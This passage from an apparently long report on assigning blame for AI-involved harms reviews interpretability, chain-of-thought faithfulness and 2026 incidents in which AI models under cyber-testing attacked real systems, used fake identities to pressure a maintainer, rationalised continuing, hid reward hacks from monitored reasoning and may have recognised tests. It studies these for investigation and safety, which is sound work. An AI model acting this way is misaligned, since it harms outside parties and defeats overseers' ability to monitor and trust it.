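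Circuits also change with the prompts used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the noise in a common estimate was often larger than the signal. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a method whose results vary much less between samples of prompts, but prompts with different wording still tended to activate different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit will stay the same, but only under limited changes to the examples.

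This may affect an investigator less than someone who wants a general account of a model. An incident has one prompt, so the investigator can analyse its exact wording. A repair based on that analysis may still fail when the prompt is worded differently. The methods can also disagree about a single prompt. When Li and Subramani applied both methods to the same example, the correlation between the two methods' scores for the components averaged only 0.36.

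### Reading internal states

Researchers can train linear probes, like those Zheng and colleagues used to find failing steps, to detect other information in a model's activations. After a deletion, an investigator could use a probe to test whether the agent's activations distinguished the live environment from a test copy. If they did, the developer could hardly argue that the agent had no way to tell the two apart, and would have to explain why the information had not prevented the deletion.

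A probe detects information in a model's activations whether or not the model used it. If the prompt contains the word "production", the activations will probably carry some trace of it even if the word has no effect on the agent's next command. To find out whether it had an effect, the investigator has to alter that trace and see whether the agent still issues the command.

False positives also limit what a probe can show. Suppose a probe gives a positive reading in 90% of runs where the agent's activations distinguish the two environments, and in 10% of runs where they don't. If the activations distinguish the environments in only 10 of every 100 comparable runs, the probe will give 9 true positives and 9 false positives, so a positive reading will be correct only half the time.

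Researchers can also mislabel the features they find. Addition is unusually easy to study because they can check a feature against every possible sum, but Ameisen and colleagues still misread some features when they first looked only at example texts. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. A feature labelled "deception" or "awareness of harm" is much harder to check. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling and scores how well each description predicts a feature's behaviour. It identified groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that got harmful advice from a small open-weight model.

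Interpretability tools have not yet met courtroom standards. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, reviewed the traces that AI systems leave for criminal investigators. They conclude that researchers have not evaluated explanation methods for their forensic value, and that the results are hard to defend in court because their uncertainty has not been quantified.

### What the model wrote about its reasons

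The chain of thought is much easier to examine, since anyone with the transcript can read it. It is also tempting to use as evidence, because it seems to show whether the AI was at fault. Researchers call it faithful if the written steps match the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they look for inconsistencies.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a different argument each time. The argument then looks like a justification for an answer that had some other cause. Models that reason at length before answering gave faithful reasoning more often, but not always.

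In other experiments, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own guess, and check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test of this kind in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the test covered only hints that pushed the model toward agreeing with the user. Researchers have also cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they changed.

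An investigator can adapt the hint experiment. If an agent read a suspicious web page before it acted, the investigator can remove the page and rerun the agent many times. If the harmful action becomes much rarer, the page influenced the action, even if the agent never mentioned the page.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended, in a training run that exposed the model's written reasoning to direct training pressure. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed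 this exposure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

The change makes a transcript that doesn't mention a shortcut weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. Suppose half of all runs involve a shortcut, and the reasoning never mentions one that the model didn't take. At the start of that training, about 10% of the transcripts with no mention of a shortcut would have come from runs that took one. By the end, about 27% would have. The training run was small and did not produce any released model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for products in use. But the result gives investigators a reason to ask the developer whether training ever penalised or rewarded what the model wrote in its reasoning.

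Written reasoning is most useful alongside other evidence. In a 2026 study of misbehaving models, Anthropic wanted to separate models that had missed a harm from models that had recognised it and acted anyway, since the two need different safeguards. It treated the written reasoning cautiously and also examined what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. There was not enough public evidence on EchoLeak to make that distinction. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares written reasoning with a graph of the model's computation and looks for mismatches. However, such graphs omit so much of the computation that a mismatch could be due to either the written reasoning or the graph.

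### From the output back to the training data

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made an output more likely. The direct test would be to remove an example, train the model again and compare the results, but that is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions approximate the answer without retraining:

effect of removing example z ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here n is the number of training examples. The vector g describes how the model's error on the output in question would change with small changes to the model's parameters, and g_z describes the same for its error on the training example. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current parameters. If "error" means how improbable the output is under the model, a positive result means that removing the example would have made the output less likely.

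The formula assumes that training has converged and that removing the example changes the parameters only slightly. For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Duplicates cause overdetermination. If a false claim appears in a thousand documents, removing any one of them has almost no effect, although together they may fully explain the error. An investigator should therefore test groups of related examples.

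Training-data attribution isn't needed to establish that the developer is a cause of the AI's error, because the model would not have produced the output if nobody had trained it. But it can add detail. If the software missed the cancer because hundreds of similar scans in its training data were mislabelled, an investigator can ask who labelled them and who checked the labels. That may lead to a data supplier rather than the developer, or back to the hospital if it adapted the model with its own scans.

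To establish fault, the investigator also has to show that a competent developer would have found the bad labels, and an influence score can't show that. Staeves and colleagues add that developers often try many training settings and keep whichever works best, so investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer introduced a property deliberately. This makes sabotage hard to prove, but it is less of an obstacle to proving carelessness, which doesn't require intent.

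Ordinary documents are usually better evidence of carelessness than the model's internals. Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with policies, test results, audits and version histories, and often leaving the model until last. If a vendor's own tests had shown that its software missed 40% of cancers in dense tissue, a memo reporting this would be stronger evidence of fault than any analysis of the model's parameters.

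### The model can be reopened, but the human can't

Activations usually disappear when a run ends. But if the complete text and the exact model survive, the developer can recompute the activations almost exactly by running the same text through the model again. Randomness in word choice doesn't affect this, because the words are already fixed. No one can reconstruct a radiologist's past thoughts this way.

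Access to the model also varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes three typical levels of access.

| Investigator | What they can usually examine | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameters, training data and logs | Read and change activations, trace training data, rerun the model |
| Company that deployed the system | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls | Reconstruct events and replay the parts it controls |
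| Outside regulator | Inputs and outputs | Test behaviour, or study a substitute model |

In one hypothetical case, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can test whether someone poisoned the training data, and the firm can look for a false document among those the assistant consulted, but the regulator needs help to do either.

The difference in records could distort how blame is allocated. An inquiry with full access to the model might produce forty pages on the software's internal errors and one paragraph on the radiologist, because nobody recorded why the radiologist didn't look. Readers may mistake the amount of evidence for the size of the contribution. A long enough search through millions of features will also turn up something that looks wrong, whether or not it affected the result. The opposite can happen when investigators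 can't examine the model, because the clearest record may then be an engineer's click on "approve".

One reply is that access to a model can clear it as well as expose its errors. Suppose investigators rerun Amazon's AI tool, and it repeats the mistake with the outdated wiki page but gives sound advice 100 times out of 100 with a corrected one. That is good evidence that the outdated page caused the mistake, and investigators can turn to whoever was supposed to maintain it. The engineer has no comparable way to prove that better advice would have led to a better decision.

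The reply is right about reruns, within limits. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the tool's advice remains a cause of the outage even if the tool worked as intended. Someone could also argue that the tool should have noticed how old the page was. Attribution graphs are much weaker evidence that the tool was not at fault, because the cause of the error may be in the part of the computation they leave out.

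A developer can also choose which tests to run and which results to release. Outsiders can check some of this work when the model is open. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone build attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no standard procedure exists for getting such evidence from the provider of a closed model, so an outside investigator depends on the cooperation of a company that may be at fault.

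## The 2026 cyber-evaluation incidents: an attribution that changed

Anthropic tests how well new models can hack by having them find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. In some of these exercises, Claude models reached the real internet and broke into outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three such incidents, and the company found a fourth in August.

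| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target when the test shut it down after 24 hours, then broke into an unrelated system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs |
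| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to quit with a command that did not work, then broke into outsiders' systems |

One outside partner, which Forkast identified as the testing firm Irregular, had built all the exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products.

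At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated and so they seemed to have acted on false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, instead found that the models had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm). The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude said.

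### Reading the reasoning

Mythos 5 expressed doubt at times in its reasoning. At one point it reasoned that publishing the package in the real repository would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. To check whether the evidence supported such conclusions, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the results as signs of a real system for only 1% of its actions. It had described them as part of the simulation for 72% and ignored the question for 27%.

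That comparison probably overstates the bias. The instruction that ruled out internet access gave the model in the exercise some reason to discount signs that its environment was real, and the copies had not seen that instruction. A fairer baseline would be a copy that had read the instructions but had not yet committed to a plan.

Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. When the monitor could read the reasoning, it accepted the model's explanation, as the investigators had in July, and flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results.

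### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and sample the model's answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in as many as 88% of its answers that they might. The figure was about 15% by action 250, and it was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

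The instruction about internet access was there from the start, while the signs of a real internet kept accumulating, so the instruction can't explain this drop. The answers are therefore better evidence of bias than the comparison with isolated copies is.

Mythos 5's acknowledgements of possible harm also varied with circumstances unrelated to the evidence. They rose from 13% to 27% when the investigators described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

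Opus 4.7 gave a different account, saying in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation to enter the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

Such concessions are hard to interpret because, as Anthropic found, the wording of a question changes the answer. The internal research model admitted at least some bias in every answer, but the questioner had already described how it had treated evidence for a simulation differently from evidence against one. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might give the same answer.

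### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling relies less on what the model says about itself. Anthropic edited transcripts at points just before important actions, reran the model from there, and used another model to judge whether the same action followed.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Acted against the target before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
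| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Clearer signs that the target was real made almost no difference to either model's conduct. Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so the added record gave it little new information. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still carried on. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore does not seem to have been what allowed the attack, which undermines the July explanation. Even after the explicit statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of its reruns.

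Opus 4.7's conduct depended much more on authorisation. The published percentages fit 48 reruns per condition. If that is the number, the notice reduced the count from 33 to 11, which is very unlikely to be chance, and 10 of the remaining 11 only read information. This suggests that a practical fix for that model is to specify which systems it may touch. None of the original prompts did this.

Mythos 5 also responded to a reminder of the task's scope, but the effect faded quickly. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

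Resampling can also show that a transcript makes a model look more cautious than it is. The research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic could not tell whether it would have stopped later in the other runs.

The method is limited because edited text and simulated results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and because the rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, which the model may continue. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising after its mistake in July, and the most persuasive evidence for its new conclusion comes from resampling.

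### Weak signals inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to compare Mythos 5's statements with its activations. The first writes a description of what an activation represents. The second measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. The second tool detected activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. The first tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated.

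These results are compatible with unstated doubt, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The description tool can produce false descriptions, and the 44 actions are hard to interpret without knowing its false-positive rate. In another test, some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing", which might reveal a hidden motive or just describe the argument the model was writing.

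### From the model back to its training

Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined, but they did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them.

Anthropic found one decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, and the released model averaged about 4.1.

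In July, the known human mistake was in the partner's test environment. In September, the fault attributed to the model was traced back to a choice its developer had made.

### Both causes were necessary

Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration therefore passes the but-for test. Mythos 5's conduct probably does too. When Anthropic reran the step at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two other Claude models, held back every time. The comparison covers only one turn, with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had begun, and Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. But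 it is good evidence that a different model could have behaved differently in the same faulty environment.

The July report had thus identified a real cause. What changed was the assessment of the models' response to it.

The test's design contributed in other ways. In another experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, so the lack of a permitted exit was probably also necessary for that break-in.

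Even "misconfiguration" may oversimplify what people did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported a closely similar case involving OpenAI and Irregular. According to its source, the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about tests that allowed internet access. Both companies are responsible for an unclear agreement, and correcting a network setting would not fix it.

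### A separate incident at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

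In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, and it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. The blogger Simon Willison attributed the attacks to the institute, writing that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

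AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that the agent's prompt wrongly implied no solution existed within the permitted scope. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking but that this can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The behaviour can therefore occur without the faulty prompt, though the prompt may still have contributed to it in the runs that had it.

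The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A later action could therefore be partly caused by something recorded in another run's transcript.

### Replaying the AISI incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined the most serious case on behalf of AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, the kind that replaces the full record when a run becomes too long. They removed words such as "persona", which wrongly suggested that real people were simulated, and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

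When asked directly after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack or prepared to do so in all 25 reruns. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

Anthropic had found that a single explicit statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan in the other incident. The difference may be due to where the evidence appeared. Anthropic put the statement in the latest result, whereas the AISI researchers put theirs in a summary of past work, and the reminder of scope had already lost much of its effect after three turns.

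Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Here too, an investigator's choice of question affects which models look inconsistent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all the arguments supported carrying on. The researchers regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning". However, they knew the maintainer was real, and people more easily overlook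 a bad argument when its conclusion is true. This objection applies less to the difference between models, because the researchers used the same list for all of them.

In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8%. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether these models had improved or had recognised the test.

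### Who investigated whom

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day AISI announced its replay study. Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness that they were being evaluated.

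Anthropic has a commercial interest in that question because it sells the newer models. It also had an interest in July, when its first explanation attributed the main failure to a partner's test environment. The September reversal is more credible because it went against that interest, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to check the analysis. But Anthropic still chose which experiments to run, and it presented its account of the problem alongside evidence that its latest products were better.

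AISI was in a similar position, because it had designed the test in which the harm nearly occurred. It admitted several of its own faults in its August report. The October study concentrated on the model's alignment, so someone who read only that study would get a lopsided picture of the causes. The two October investigations were not fully independent, because the organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings.

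A related problem is that the investigators relied on language models. Anthropic used them heavily to classify results, and Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the models' behaviour, although Opus 5 was also one of the models under test.

Both organisations turned to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had missed the Opus 4.6 incident when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, but found it while gathering material for METR's review. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Its agreement with METR covers all four incidents, runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

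An outside reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the review. For a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, that their conclusions did not change, and that they expect different terms in future. METR's review of the AISI incident had not yet appeared when the replay study was published.

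## How far people who assign blame agree

Two outside reviewers with no stake in a case can still read the same records differently. Researchers measure how consistently people assign blame by having several of them judge the same case. They look for bias by changing a detail that arguably should not matter, such as how the case ended, and checking whether the judgements shift.

### Would better care have saved the patient?

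Some of the best evidence on consistency comes from medicine, where doctors have long reviewed one another's fatal cases. A reviewer who asks whether better care would have saved a patient is applying the but-for test. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study in which trained doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely so. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* described these figures as similar to those of other studies. But even the average of two reviewers' ratings had a reliability of only 0.34, on a scale from 0, where differences in ratings are all noise, to 1, where they come only from differences between the cases.

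A critique in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) faulted the study because the researchers had not chosen cases for repeat review at random and because 6% of 111 deaths is only seven patients.

A larger study found even less consistency. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 13 physicians rated the preventability of 480 deaths from 0 to 100, with four ratings per death. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14. The study reports 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, but the usual formula for averaging, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k reviewers with individual reliability r, gives only about 0.39. Reliability was low partly because about 80% of the ratings were zero, so the deaths differed little in ways that reviewers could agree about.

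Doctors agree more about what happened than about whether someone could have prevented it. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on whether a patient had suffered an adverse event, but only fair agreement on whether it was preventable. Studies like this often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

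κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When reviewers in that study named the cause of an event, they agreed in 78% of cases, but kappa was only 0.5, because chance alone would have produced agreement in about 56%. There were nine such cases, and the 95% interval for kappa ran from 0 to 1, so the result gives almost no information about how well doctors agree on causes.

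### Finding causes and sorting them

Accident investigators have tried to improve consistency with standard lists of causes. The best studied is aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). The US Department of Defense added 147 detailed codes to it, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence". In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008), 123 naval aviators training as safety officers applied these codes to one of two real accidents.

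| | Aeroplane accident | Helicopter accident |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 58 | 65 |
| Codes that at least half of them selected | 7 | 10 |
| Of these, codes with acceptable agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Codes that most of them rejected | 139 | 137 |
| Of these, codes with acceptable agreement | 72% | 88% |
| Codes that two experts selected | 21 | 26 |
| Of these, codes that trainees selected more often than chance | 6 | 9 |

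The zeros overstate the disagreement because O'Connor's standard for acceptable agreement on a yes-or-no choice requires almost nine in ten trainees to give the same answer. "Overconfidence" fell short of that standard in the helicopter case even though 86% of trainees selected it. A more serious weakness is that the trainees reliably identified only about a third of the causes that the experts had found.

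People also disagreed when they worked in teams, as real investigators do. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 trainee safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. The groups reached at least 50% agreement on 91.0% of the codes they left out, but on only 14.6% of the codes they selected.

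People dispute what such results mean for HFACS. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that three of those papers had acceptable overall figures only because raters agreed about codes that plainly did not apply. Shappell replied that the original scheme has 19 categories and did not include the 147 codes. He added that some studies had made people find the causes before classifying them, whereas analysts normally use HFACS to classify causes that an investigation has already found.

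This is a reasonable defence of HFACS as a filing system, and other studies support it. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), 125 safety professionals sorted 95 ready-made causes reliably. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two experts who labelled ready-made facts from accident reports reached a kappa of 0.83 to 0.91. But even sorting is not always reliable. In *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, which covered 523 accidents, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across categories. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found low consensus among both air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists.

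People who assign blame for a joint error have to find its causes themselves. The experts who marked faulty steps in AI agents' transcripts for MP-Bench had to find those steps, and they agreed unanimously on few of them. Published agreement figures often cover only the easier part of the work. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* reports a kappa of 0.95 for agreement on the type of incident, but a single researcher coded the contributing factors in each report, so there is no comparable figure for those factors.

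### Knowing how it ended

Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong in the same direction. One possible cause is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some readers that one of the four had occurred and told others nothing about the result. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about one third, while those told that the British had won put it above one half. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias persisted. Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants in 2021 and found the effect again.

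Outcome bias is a related tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Professionals show it too. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases of injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

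Someone reviewing a missed cancer knows where the tumour is, so the scan looks easier to read than it was for the radiologist. The software's error may look more obvious for the same reason. Hindsight could therefore lead reviewers to overstate the fault of both, and adding more reviewers would not correct this if they all knew the diagnosis.

### When a person and a machine both err

Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and AI mostly use vignettes, short invented cases in which researchers can change one detail at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first. Either could be a human or a machine. In every case the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated each driver from 0 to 100.

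Participants blamed the second driver far more than the main driver when only the second driver erred, by steering a safe car into a pedestrian. It hardly mattered whether that second driver was a human or a machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Material | Participants | Extra blame on the human |
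|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short description | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | Short description | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | Mock newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | Mock newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. The smallest effect, 2.6 points out of 100, came from the most representative sample and would rarely change a verdict on its own. Study 1 suggests that the gap arises because the human's presence protects the machine from blame, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. A machine that drove badly received 57 points when a human was supposed to monitor it and 68 when another machine was, although it drove the same way in both cases.

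*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Greg Nyilasy and colleagues, reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that made a harmful mistake with loan applications. The text did not indicate which member was responsible, and participants divided responsibility between the two on a single slider. They assigned a person 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human. The standardised effect size d (the difference divided by the typical spread of answers) ranged from 0.24 to 0.71.

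That does not always mean people held the human more responsible than the AI. In the first study, participants imagined themselves in the team and gave themselves 47.8 points out of 100 when their partner was an AI, which left slightly more than half for the AI. With a human partner, they gave themselves only 40.8. The slider also requires participants to divide a fixed total, which separate ratings do not. Someone who thinks a machine can't be morally responsible for anything has to assign all 100 points to the human, even if the human did little wrong.

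The answers also varied more when an AI was involved. In the first three studies, the standard deviation was between 23 and 33 points for teams with an AI, compared with 11 to 24 for teams of two humans. Most people split responsibility roughly equally between two human colleagues when they had no other information. They agreed less about how to split it between a person and an AI, and this inconsistency is a problem in addition to any bias.

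### Who chose and who obeyed

Another set of experiments seems to suggest the opposite. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied who decided to hack into bank accounts and who did it. Participants rated the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
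| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

In the second row people blame the AI more, but there the human asked only for something harmless. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the human more when both parties erred, so the two results are compatible. Carro and Lagnado found a similar pattern when they reversed the roles. A human who chose to hack received 94 points, compared with 74 for an AI. A human who carried out someone else's order to hack received 87, compared with 47 for an AI, presumably because people think a human could have refused.

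Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such penalty. Across three studies with 628 participants, using cases from driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Both parties acted autonomously and neither supervised the other, which may be why the penalty disappeared. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI teammate as less autonomous, and that this statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points assigned to the human in their second study. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The studies by Meier and colleagues may also have been too small to detect a difference as slight as the one in Awad's national sample.

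Participants in Awad's studies blamed the human more both as main driver and as monitor, so formal supervision can't be the whole explanation. Acting last also made little consistent difference in those studies, with effects from 6.8 points less blame to 1.7 points more. In Carro and Lagnado's cases, the party that did the hacking received more blame if it had also chosen to hack, but an AI that hacked on a human's orders did not. Having a real choice seems to affect blame more than being closest to the harm.

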